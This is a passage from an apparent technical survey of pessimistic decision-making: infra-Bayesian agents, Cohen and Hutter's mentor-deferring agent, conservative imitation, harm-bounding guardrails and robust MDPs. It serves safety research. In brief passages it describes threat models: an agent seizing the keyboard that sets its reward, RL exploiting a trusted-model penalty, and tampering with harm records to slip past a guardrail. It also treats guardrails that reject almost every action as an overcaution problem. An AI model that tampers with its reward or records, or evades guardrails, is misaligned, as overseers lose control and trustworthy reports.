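Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent needs its reward function to update its beliefs, because the offset is an amount of reward. Suppose yellow pays $y$ dollars instead of one. Before the draw, planning to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow guarantees $2y/3$, and planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3. Black is the better plan only if $y$ is above 50 cents. So two agents with the same credal set and the same observation can be right to bet differently if a yellow ball would have paid them different amounts.

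The update also depends on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the matching environment, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reversing environment, if the coin lands tails, the agent earns 0.5 whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, the agent earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which environment it is in and doesn't assign probabilities to the two.

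| If tails, say | If heads, say | Matching environment | Reversing environment | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "tails" | "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| "heads" | "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the coin lands heads, conditioning doesn't help the agent tell the two environments apart, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so an agent that conditions is indifferent. But if it would have said "tails" on tails, the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25, and it should say "tails" now. If it had foolishly planned to say "heads" on tails, the offsets would be 0 and 0.25, and it should say "heads". With a random device that the environment can't foresee, the agent could do better than any row of the table. It guarantees 0.625 if it always says "tails"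 on tails and says "heads" a quarter of the time on heads.

Kosoy answers the objection that an agent looking at heads has no reason to care what would have happened on tails by pointing out that a similar complaint applies to Bayes' rule, since priors are subjective and nothing forces an agent to keep an earlier one. She wants consistency because regret bounds measure an agent's performance from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm designed to satisfy them should go on planning from that standpoint. She allows exceptions, such as an agent that trusts its later reasoning more because it has since run some computations. Regret bounds give someone designing a learning algorithm a good reason to want consistency, but they don't prove that a person at the urn who switches to red is making a mistake.

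### Priors over laws

An agent will usually have several laws in mind, and infra-Bayesianism gives each law $\Lambda_i$ an ordinary prior weight $\zeta_i$. Kosoy and Appel prove an analogue of Bayes' theorem, in which the agent updates each hypothesis separately and then multiplies its weight by

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}\left[\mathbf{1}_{E} + g\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not } E}\right] - \underline{\mathbb{E}}\left[g\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{not } E}\right].$$

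This is the guaranteed reward if everything goes perfectly after $E$ minus the guaranteed reward if everything goes as badly as possible after $E$. It replaces the probability of the observation, and equals that probability for a single distribution.

For the urn and the observation "not yellow", the factor is 1 if yellow pays a dollar and 1/3 if yellow pays nothing. These are the highest and lowest probabilities of "not yellow" that the urn allows. Suppose the agent initially gives equal weight to this urn and to another with 30 balls of each colour, for which the factor is 2/3 in both cases. After "not yellow", the weight of the urn with unknown contents rises to 0.6 if yellow pays a dollar and falls to 0.33 if yellow pays nothing. So the reward function can change which hypothesis an observation favours.

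To measure how well a policy does against a law, Gelb compares it with the best policy for that law:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \Lambda, \gamma) = \max_{\pi'} V_{\Lambda}^{\gamma}(\pi') - V_{\Lambda}^{\gamma}(\pi).$$

This is maximin regret for a whole history. A policy's infra-regret is the average of this regret over the prior, $\sum_i \zeta_i\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \Lambda_i, \gamma)$. A policy is infra-Bayes optimal if it has the highest prior-weighted average of guaranteed rewards. Such a policy also has the lowest infra-regret, because the first term of the regret doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

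A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, whose regret against every law in the class tends to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The policy for a given $\gamma$ can't depend on the law, because the agent doesn't know which laws hold. The main result is that if a learnable class is countable and the prior gives every law in it positive weight, then infra-Bayes optimal policies learn the class.

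The proof is short. Let $\pi_\gamma$ be a family of policies that learns the class, and pick a small $\varepsilon$. Since the weights sum to 1, finitely many laws carry all but $\varepsilon/2$ of the weight. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the regret of $\pi_\gamma$ is below $\varepsilon/2$ on each of these, and on the rest it is at most 1. The infra-regret of $\pi_\gamma$ is therefore below $\varepsilon$. The optimal policy $\pi^*_\gamma$ has an infra-regret at least as low, and no single term of the sum can exceed the total, so

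$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi^*_\gamma, \Lambda_j, \gamma) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\zeta_j}.$$

For any fixed law $\Lambda_j$, we can make the right side as small as we like. With a prior weight of 0.01 and an infra-regret of 0.001, the regret against that law is at most 0.1.

If the true environment satisfies one or more laws in the class, a sufficiently patient agent earns nearly the highest maximin value among those laws, or more. The same holds in the bandit setting over many rounds.

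The theorem gives no rate of learning and no way to compute the optimal policy. It also leaves open which classes are learnable. If the left-hand door leads into a trap under one law and the right-hand door does under another, no policy can have vanishing regret against both. Other laws are learnable only because no policy can guarantee any reward under them. Suppose the agent earns a reward for each coin toss it predicts correctly, and a law allows every toss to have a different bias, chosen with knowledge of the agent's policy. Any deterministic policy could then be wrong every time, so all of them guarantee 0 and have zero regret. If the coin's bias is unknown but fixed, the agent can learn it by counting.

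### Can worst cases have probabilities?

Some readers find it odd to combine a prior with worst-case reasoning. The agent has a probability distribution over laws, but each law contains a set of probability distributions, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of that set. These readers may ask why chance should decide which law applies if an imagined adversary decides everything within the law. They may also ask what the probability of a hypothesis could mean if the truth is more complex than any hypothesis.

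One of Kosoy's replies is that the prior is optional. Learning theory has long used both average regret and worst-case regret, and her papers with Appel prove bounds that hold for every model in a class, without any prior. One could also replace the prior with a set of priors, an approach that includes both kinds of regret as special cases.

She also explains where the weights might come from. An agent could start with a simplicity prior over exact hypotheses that are too complex to use, and replace each with a tractable law that describes it only in part. Each law inherits the weight of the hypothesis it replaces. On this account, a law's weight is not the probability that the law is true, because several laws can be true at once, and their weights needn't sum to 1.

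Her remaining argument is that the weights set priorities among laws. Complex laws take longer to learn, so no agent can have equally low regret against all laws. Averaging regret over a prior allows more regret on laws with small weight, and in the proof this appears as a factor of $1/\zeta_j$ in the bound for law $j$.

This last reply seems the strongest, because it doesn't require the weights to be beliefs. Mixing also has a practical advantage, which can be seen in Appel's example of a gambler at a row of slot machines who might be killed by a meteor at any moment. Suppose a law under which the machines work normally has a weight of 0.95, and a law under which anything can happen has a weight of 0.05. The second law guarantees nothing under any policy, so it adds the same amount to every policy's value and doesn't affect the choice. If the gambler instead merged both possibilities into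 one law, no policy would guarantee anything, and the gambler would have no reason to prefer any machine. With the mixture, the second law does have a small influence if some action keeps its value even when a meteor is coming. For example, a gambler who would be glad to have phoned home might do so if it meant giving up little.

In the short run, however, the weights can determine what the agent does. Suppose a cautious law guarantees 0.5 for the first policy and 0.3 for the second, while a more specific law guarantees 0.6 for the first and 0.9 for the second. The agent picks the first policy if the cautious law has more than 60 percent of the weight and the second if it has less. The learning theorem makes the exact weights unimportant only in the limit and for learnable classes.

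### Environments that predict the policy

An ordinary environment responds to an agent's actions, but a predictor may respond to what the agent would do. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars. A predictor puts a million dollars in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The contents depend on the agent's policy, so no single ordinary environment describes the problem, but a law can, because the worst case within a law depends on the policy.

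Kosoy and Appel represent the problem as two environments, one for each prediction. If the agent acts contrary to the environment's fixed prediction, it goes to "Nirvana" and receives an enormous reward.

| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 dollars | Nirvana | 1,000,000 dollars |
| Take both | Nirvana | 1,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

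A worst-case planner ignores any environment that would send it to Nirvana, so it plans as if the prediction were always right. It therefore takes one box. Without Nirvana, the agent would take both boxes, because the one box might be empty and taking it alone would guarantee nothing. Contributions can produce the same effect if the probability vanishes after a false prediction, since missing probability counts as no loss.

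The trick works only if the agent has a chance to prove the prediction wrong. In a problem due to Derek Parfit, a driver finds the agent stranded in the desert and will take it to the city only if he predicts that it will pay him on arrival. Suppose dying is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. If the driver is right 99 percent of the time, an agent that would pay expects $0.99 \times 0.4 = 0.396$, and one that wouldn't expects $0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.005$. With the trick, an agent that would pay also reaches Nirvana in the environment that predicts refusal, but only if the driver takes it to the city, which happens 1 percent of the time. If Nirvana is worth 100, the agent expects 1 in that environment, so the worst case for paying is still 0.396. If Nirvana is worth only 1, the worst case for paying falls to 0.01, barely above the 0.005 for refusing. If the driver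 is never wrong, the agent never reaches the city in that environment, so both policies guarantee only 0, even if Nirvana is infinitely valuable.

The relevant condition, pseudocausality, is roughly that what the agent would do in a situation can affect the outcome only if that situation has a chance of arising under its policy. The perfect driver violates this condition because an agent that would refuse to pay never gets the opportunity to refuse. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem that relates optimal policies for the translated problem to those for the original when pseudocausality holds. The paper treats Newcomb's problem and its relatives as situations the agent meets repeatedly, so that it can learn how the predictor behaves.

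## Pessimism over the most probable world models

If a trap may lie behind either of two doors, an infra-Bayesian agent has no safe way to learn which door to take. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an agent for environments of this kind. It keeps a Bayesian posterior over ordinary hypotheses, each a complete description of the environment, but it plans for the worst of the most probable ones. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter assume realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses is true, so the agent hedges only against uncertainty about which one.

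### The agent's plan

Let $w(\nu \mid h)$ be the posterior weight of world model $\nu$ after history $h$. The agent ranks its models by weight and collects them in that order until their total weight exceeds a fixed fraction $\beta$. The result is the set of top models, $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}(h)$. With weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and a $\beta$ of 0.95, the running totals are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98, so the agent stops after three models. It then follows the policy

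$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}(h)} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h),$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ is the policy's value in $\nu$ from history $h$ onwards. Suppose the agent can take a shortcut or its usual route, with these values:

| | Model 1 (0.60) | Model 2 (0.30) | Model 3 (0.08) | Model 4 (0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Usual route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

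A Bayesian who averages over all four models values the shortcut at 0.818 and the usual route at 0.582, and so takes the shortcut. The pessimistic agent compares each route's worst case among the first three models, which is 0.1 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the usual route, and so takes the usual route. With a $\beta$ of 0.85, it would consider only the first two models and take the shortcut. The agent uses the models' weights only to choose which models to consider, and ignores them when it compares worst cases.

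At every step, the agent conditions each model by Bayes' rule and then chooses its top models and its plan afresh. This kind of updating made the cautious bettor at Ellsberg's urn switch from black to red, so the pessimistic agent can also reverse its plans. Cohen and Hutter do not require dynamic consistency.

### Deferring to the mentor

A pessimistic agent avoids novelty, so it learns little on its own. The mentor makes up for this by showing the agent what other actions lead to. The agent keeps a second posterior, over models of the mentor's policy, and updates it only on steps where the mentor acted.

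At each step the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors and computes $X$, the value of following that mentor model in that world model. Let $Y$ be the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan, and $Z$ a fresh positive random number. The agent defers if

$$X > Y + Z \quad \text{or} \quad Y = 0.$$

$Z$ must have some chance of falling below any given positive number and some chance of exceeding 1. A uniform draw between 0 and 2 meets both conditions. In the example $Y$ is 0.5, so if the sampled models give $X = 0.9$, the agent defers when $Z$ is below 0.4, which happens 20 percent of the time. Because $Z$ can be arbitrarily small, even a small gap in the mentor's favour will eventually lead to deferral if it persists.

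### What the agent achieves

The results rest on three main assumptions. The true environment $\mu$ belongs to a countable class of world models and has positive prior weight. The mentor's policy belongs to a countable class of mentor models and also has positive prior weight. The rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some fixed positive number, although its models may predict a reward of 0. This last assumption ensures that the case $Y = 0$ arises only finitely often. There are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards, but the environment can depend on the entire history and may contain traps.

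The first result, the merging of top opinions, extends Blackwell and Dubins's theorem from the Bayesian mixture to every model in the top set. With probability one,

$$\max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}(h_t)} d(\nu, \mu \mid h_t) \to 0,$$

where $d$ is the two models' largest disagreement about the probability of any future event under the agent's policy.

The proof starts from the known fact that each model either merges with the truth or loses all its weight. This is not enough when there are infinitely many models, because one false model might hold a tenth of the weight this year and another might hold it next year. Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of the individual weights add up to 1. A finite group of models therefore ends up with nearly all the weight, and each model in the group must merge with the truth. After some point, no model outside the group has enough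 weight to enter the top set.

The second result is that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t \to \infty}\ \left( V^{\pi^{\beta}}_{\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi^{m}}_{\mu}(h_t) \right) \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

Suppose instead that the mentor's policy were better by some fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The true world model and the true mentor model never lose all their weight, so at each such step the agent has at least some fixed chance of sampling both, noticing the gap and deferring. By deferring repeatedly, the agent learns what the mentor's policy leads to over the next step, then over progressively longer horizons. Once all the top models are right about the next $k$ steps, the mentor's advantage must come from later steps, because the agent would already be planning to copy the mentor over the first $k$. But rewards more than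 $k$ steps away add at most $\gamma^k$ to the value, which for $\gamma = 0.9$ is less than 0.01 once $k$ reaches 44. As $k$ grows, this bound falls below the fixed margin, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument applies to every pair of world model and mentor model that keeps its weight. So $X$ eventually stops exceeding $Y$ by any fixed amount, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. The agent may still defer infinitely often, for example if the probability at step $t$ is $1/t$.

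These guarantees include no convergence rate, and they compare the agent's policy with the mentor's starting from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already fallen into a trap, the mentor would also do badly from there, so the comparison holds trivially.

The agent can also surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent's long-run share of heads exceeds one half for every value of $\beta$, so even extreme pessimism does not turn the agent into an imitator.

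### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. An event $E$ is a set of histories that end in an action, and it happens when the agent's history becomes one of them. For this result, the class of world models must include every model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, and a program must be able to check for $E$ within slightly tighter limits.

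Let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true environment in which all rewards are 0 forever once $E$ has happened. Then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of the copy. The bound covers the agent's entire lifetime. If $E$ ever happens, the first occurrence almost certainly follows an action that the mentor chose.

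Until $E$ happens, the true model and the copy make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. The inverse of the true model's weight is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value, so the chance that the weight ever drops to a hundredth of its prior value is at most 1 percent. The same bound applies to the copy's weight as long as $E$ has not happened. The models outside the top set have a total weight below $1-\beta$, so a copy with more weight than that must be inside the set. Any plan that begins by causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers that plan, and otherwise it defers.

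The designers don't need to know how to define $E$, as long as $E$ is simple enough. Michael Cohen (2020) gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" in the AI Alignment Forum post that announced the paper under the same title.

The theorem only rules out actions that cause $E$ immediately. Taking an action that has at least a certain probability of causing $E$ years later is also an event, but Cohen notes that it may be much harder to compute than $E$. For example, a flood is easier to recognize than an action that will cause one.

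The protection also ends the first time $E$ happens. If the mentor causes $E$ and the agent then receives a nonzero reward, this refutes the copy, which predicted a reward of 0. The agent may then cause $E$ whenever it expects more reward from doing so. For example, a mentor who once drives through a red light removes the precedent against driving through red lights. The precedent against doing so in front of a school remains, but that event is more specific and takes longer to describe, so the corresponding copy has a smaller prior weight.

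As a corollary, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take, provided that a program can identify those actions within the limits. This does not help if the mentor has even a tiny chance of taking each possible action by mistake, because then there is no action the mentor would never take.

### How much pessimism safety requires

The theorem holds for every event in the class, but no single $\beta$ works for all of them. Suppose each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight, the true model has a weight of 0.01, and checking for $E$ adds 20 bits. Then $w(\mu_E)$ is about $10^{-8}$. To keep the failure probability below 1 percent, $1-\beta$ must be at most $10^{-10}$. The top models then have to cover all but one ten-billionth of the posterior, and each further bit halves the share the agent may leave out.

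Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first actions, so that the true model has a large weight by the time the agent takes over. In the example, this could improve the requirement by at most a factor of 100. Observations before $E$ cannot change the ratio between the true model and its copy, so the 20 bits remain however long the training lasts.

The theorem applies to good and neutral events as well as bad ones. Let $E$ be the arrival of step 1,000. Every action at that step causes $E$, so if the copy is in the top set, every plan has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent defers. The mentor acts, nothing terrible follows, and the copy is refuted. An agent with a very high $\beta$ will need to defer in this way over many harmless new events.

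In the forum post, Cohen doubts that the agent would be useful if it were pessimistic enough to justify confidence in its safety. It would need more observations before it began to act, and it might never become much better than a human. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah raises the same problem for any method that uses no knowledge of human values, since such a method may not be able to rule out every catastrophe and still produce a competitive system.

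The paper's argument that such an agent would be useful is informal. An agent that is 99 percent pessimistic should act on any pattern that is more than 99 percent certain given its evidence, and people very often miss such patterns. But the safety calculation above requires a $\beta$ far higher than 0.99, so the two arguments apply to different agents.

The gap may matter less for patterns that the agent can check by watching. If each observation doubles the odds in favour of a pattern, moving from even odds to a hundred to one takes seven observations, and moving from even odds to ten billion to one takes 34. But if two models differ only about an action that nobody has tried, watching cannot show which one is right. The agent surpassed the coin-tossing mentor by choosing between two actions that the mentor already used. A new drug or machine is a harder case, and a very pessimistic agent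 may wait forever for the mentor to try it first.

Cohen expects that much less pessimism would be enough to prevent one important danger. Suppose two hypotheses fit an agent's rewards equally well. In the first, reward depends on how satisfied its operators are. In the second, it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If the second is true, the best plan is to seize the keyboard. An agent that takes both hypotheses seriously will not do this, because it would dissatisfy the operators and so be worthless under the first hypothesis. $\beta$ only has to be high enough to include that hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter do not claim that this settles the matter, and they recommend demanding more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

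### Imitating a demonstrator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies the same idea to an agent that tries to imitate a demonstrator instead of maximizing reward. The agent keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. With the weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the first three models qualify again.

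The imitator takes each action with the smallest probability that any top model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose three top models give "left" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and so give "right" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The imitator then goes left with probability 0.2, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.5. It would ask less often if the models agreed more closely.

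If the demonstrator's true policy has prior weight $w$, it stays in the top set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. The probabilities $\theta_t$ of asking satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Unlike the guarantees for the pessimistic agent, this is an explicit bound, but a very loose one. With two actions, a $w$ of 0.01 and an $\alpha$ of 0.0001, the right side is about $5 \times 10^{15}$, so an imitator that asked at every step would respect the bound for the first five quadrillion steps.

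In a simulation, the imitator did much better. It had to learn how a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients, who would quit if their recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. There were about half a million possible demonstrators, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked an average of 487 times, about 4 percent of the recommendations it had to make, and no client ever quit.

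The paper's last theorem covers events that the demonstrator would cause only rarely, whereas the theorem on precedent covers only first occurrences. If the environment treats the demonstrator and the imitator alike, an event that is sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator. But with the numbers above, the bound is uninformative unless the event's probability under the demonstrator has tens of thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge two weaknesses. The true policy must be in the class, and choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of that policy's prior weight.

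*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why taking the minimum matters. A common way to restrain a reward-maximizing agent is to penalize it for departing from a model of trusted behaviour. The penalty measures how much evidence an observer would get that the agent, rather than the trusted model, was acting. Suppose the trusted model is a Bayesian mixture over possible demonstrators. Each candidate demonstrator has a variant that behaves identically until some simple unprecedented event and then maximizes reward. Data collected before the event cannot rule out these variants. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variants together keep about a millionth of the weight, so the penalty for acting like them is small, even if the real demonstrator never would.

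The variants are built like the copy $\mu_E$ but have the opposite effect. A mixture allows an action if any unrefuted model permits it, whereas an imitator that takes the minimum prevents the action if any credible model forbids it. More data help the mixture very little, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so there are always more opportunities to switch. In an experiment with the language model Mixtral, reinforcement learning exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with results that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call bad but not catastrophic.

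### Bounding the probability of harm

A pessimistic posterior can also be used to check another agent's actions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that rejects any proposed action whose probability of harm might exceed a threshold. The true probability is unknown, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on it. Suppose the four models with weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 put the probability of harm at 0.01, 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.1, a guardrail that used the posterior average, 0.07, would allow the action, but one that used the highest estimate among the three most probable models, 0.5, would reject it.

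Their main bound uses the top set from the work on imitation. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every proposed action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \ \le\ \max_{i\, \in\, \text{top set}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i).$$

The proof again relies on the fact that the true world model's weight rarely falls far. The observations can depend on one another and on the agent's behaviour.

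If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule: it picks the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm. In the example, this is the third theory, with a product of 0.04. From some time on, the selected theory's harm estimate is at least the true probability of harm. But the theorem doesn't specify when that time comes, and the rule can fail before then. If the fourth theory were true, for example, the third theory's estimate of 0.5 would be too low.

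Data cannot establish what counts as harm if the records are unreliable. Under one theory, the harm variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and under another, it is 1 when someone has recorded harm. The two theories make identical predictions as long as the records are accurate, and the first false record is evidence for the second theory. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories remain in the top set until that record appears. If the first theory treats tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

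Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a ten-armed slot machine that explodes if it pays too much. The agent could observe ten yes-or-no features of each arm but not which of them raised the reward, leaving 1,024 possible theories. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often caused an explosion. At values of $\alpha$ in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the posterior average.

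That tie counts against pessimism less than it seems to, because the experimenters drew the true theory from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The posterior average was therefore right on average, and pessimism had no mistaken prior to correct. A fairer test would use a prior that is badly wrong about the dangerous cases. But the experiment does confirm how much the guarantee restricts the agent. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 99 percent confidence requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00001, in the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

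Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest a mentor as a remedy. They also want bounds for theories that explain only part of the evidence, which would remove the need for one theory that is right about everything. Incomplete models remove that need in forecasting, but nobody has yet combined them with these bounds on harm.

### Work since 2025

Several later proposals keep the posterior and change what the agent does when it is unsure. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) keeps the mentor but plans with the full Bayesian mixture, and the agent defers to the mentor whenever the highest value it can expect falls to −1 or below. Unlike the 2020 agent, this agent has a rate. In the first $T$ steps, it spends an expected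 number of steps on the order of $T^{2/3}\log T$ exploring with the mentor, and only a constant number deferring for safety. Ignoring constant factors, exploration takes up 14 percent of the first million steps and 2 percent of the first billion.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict, using a Bayesian posterior over theories to guard against overconfidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops a guardrail for a predictor whose answers might themselves cause harm. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount relative to silence. If the risk of harm is 1 percent with silence and 2 percent with the answer, the log-odds rise by about 0.70. The guardrail measures the increase so that it does not block an answer because of harm that would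 have happened anyway.

All the Bayesian agents in this section need a posterior that no computer can calculate exactly for a rich class of models. Cohen suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary that searches for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) examines how much prediction error such agents can tolerate, given that their own actions determine which predictions matter. It derives margins within which an approximate predictor leads to the same decisions about deferring to a mentor as an exact one. It also gives a counterexample in which preserving those decisions does not ensure that the agent avoids the event, so an agent using an approximation could defer at the right moments and still lose the protection of the theorem on precedent.

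## Planning against errors in an estimated model

An agent may have only one estimated model and some idea of how wrong each number in it could be, rather than a posterior over possible worlds. If it can bound the errors, it can plan for every model within those bounds. Robust Markov decision processes, which date to 1973, formalize this kind of planning. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning applies a similar idea to agents that learn from a fixed set of records.

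### The worst-case Bellman equation

A Markov decision process has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$, whatever happened earlier, and the agent receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the table of transition probabilities $P$ belongs to an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. It looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return:

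$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

The set usually surrounds an estimate $\widehat{P}$, called the nominal model. For example, it can contain all tables whose entries differ from the estimated ones by at most $\varepsilon$, with a smaller $\varepsilon$ for transitions with more data (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

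Suppose the set limits each state-action pair separately, so that $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ contains the allowed distributions over the next state. The best guaranteed value $v(s)$ then satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation, which *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) credits to two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui:

$$v(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\big].$$

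The ordinary Bellman equation uses the estimated distribution instead of taking the minimum. To solve the robust version, the agent starts with any guess for $v$, computes the right side for every state, and uses the results as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ that error falls below 1 percent of its initial size within 44 rounds. The optimal policy needs only one fixed action for each state.

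For example, a delivery robot earns 1 a day on a fast route and 0.8 a day on a slow one, until it breaks down for good. On the fast route, the estimated chance of a breakdown is 3 percent a day, but it could be anything from 0 to 6 percent. On the slow route, the estimate is 1 percent, and the range is 0.5 to 1.5 percent. If the robot takes the same route every day and breaks down with probability $q$, its return is $r/(1-\gamma(1-q))$. For $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives:

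| | Estimated model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 7.87 | 6.49 |
| Slow route | 7.34 | 7.05 |

A planner that trusts the estimates takes the fast route, and a robust planner takes the slow one.

### Rectangularity

The Bellman equation relies on rectangularity. A set is rectangular if any allowed distribution for one state-action pair can occur together with any allowed distribution for every other pair. The minimum in the equation selects the worst distribution for each pair separately, and these distributions together form a complete transition table. If the set is rectangular, it contains this table, so a single allowed environment produces all the local worst cases. Otherwise the table may lie outside the set, and $v$ may be lower than the true guarantee.

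Grand-Clément proves that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is rectangular after all mixtures of its members are added.

One of his examples shows what the equation gets wrong when errors are linked. The agent makes a single decision and is equally likely to face either of two states. The same unknown probability $p$ affects both. In the first state, the agent's best action pays $1-p$ on average. In the second, it can pass and get 0, or gamble and get $2p-1$ on average. A planner that treats the states separately assumes that $p$ is 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. It therefore passes in the second state, and its guarantee is 0. But $p$ can't be both 0 and 1. If the agent gambles half the time in the second state, its expected reward is

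$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

for every value of $p$, because what it loses in one state it gains in the other.

Linked errors are common. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, point out that a joint confidence region for a whole transition table limits the errors together, so a large error in one entry means the others must be smaller. In medicine, a patient's genetic background may affect many transitions at once. A rectangular set, which lets each error vary independently, can greatly overstate the worst-case loss. Suppose a plan's loss is the sum of 100 errors, and a joint region limits the sum of their squares to $\varepsilon^2$. The loss is then at most $10\varepsilon$. But each error can reach $\varepsilon$ on its own, so a rectangular set that contains the region must allow all of them to reach it together,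 for a loss of $100\varepsilon$.

A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the worst case vary freely between states but allows links between the actions available in the same state. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent returns to the same junction every second step. One exit leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a room that gives none, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If the uncertainty set treats the exits separately, both may lead to the empty room, and the agent can't guarantee any reward. If the set links them, the agent can choose an exit at random on each visit, which guarantees an expected return of 2.37 with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the layout also never changes, the agent can guarantee 4.29 by choosing at random on the first visit and then always using the exit that leads to the reward.

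The worst-case equation gives the same answer whether or not the set includes mixtures of the two layouts, so it misses this last policy. In the even mixture, each exit leads to a random room on every visit, so there is nothing to learn. Adding mixtures was harmless for the urn of red and black balls because the agent mixed distributions over final outcomes. Mixing distributions over whole histories would be harmless here too, since it amounts to one coin toss that fixes the layout for good, but mixing transition tables amounts to a new toss on every visit.

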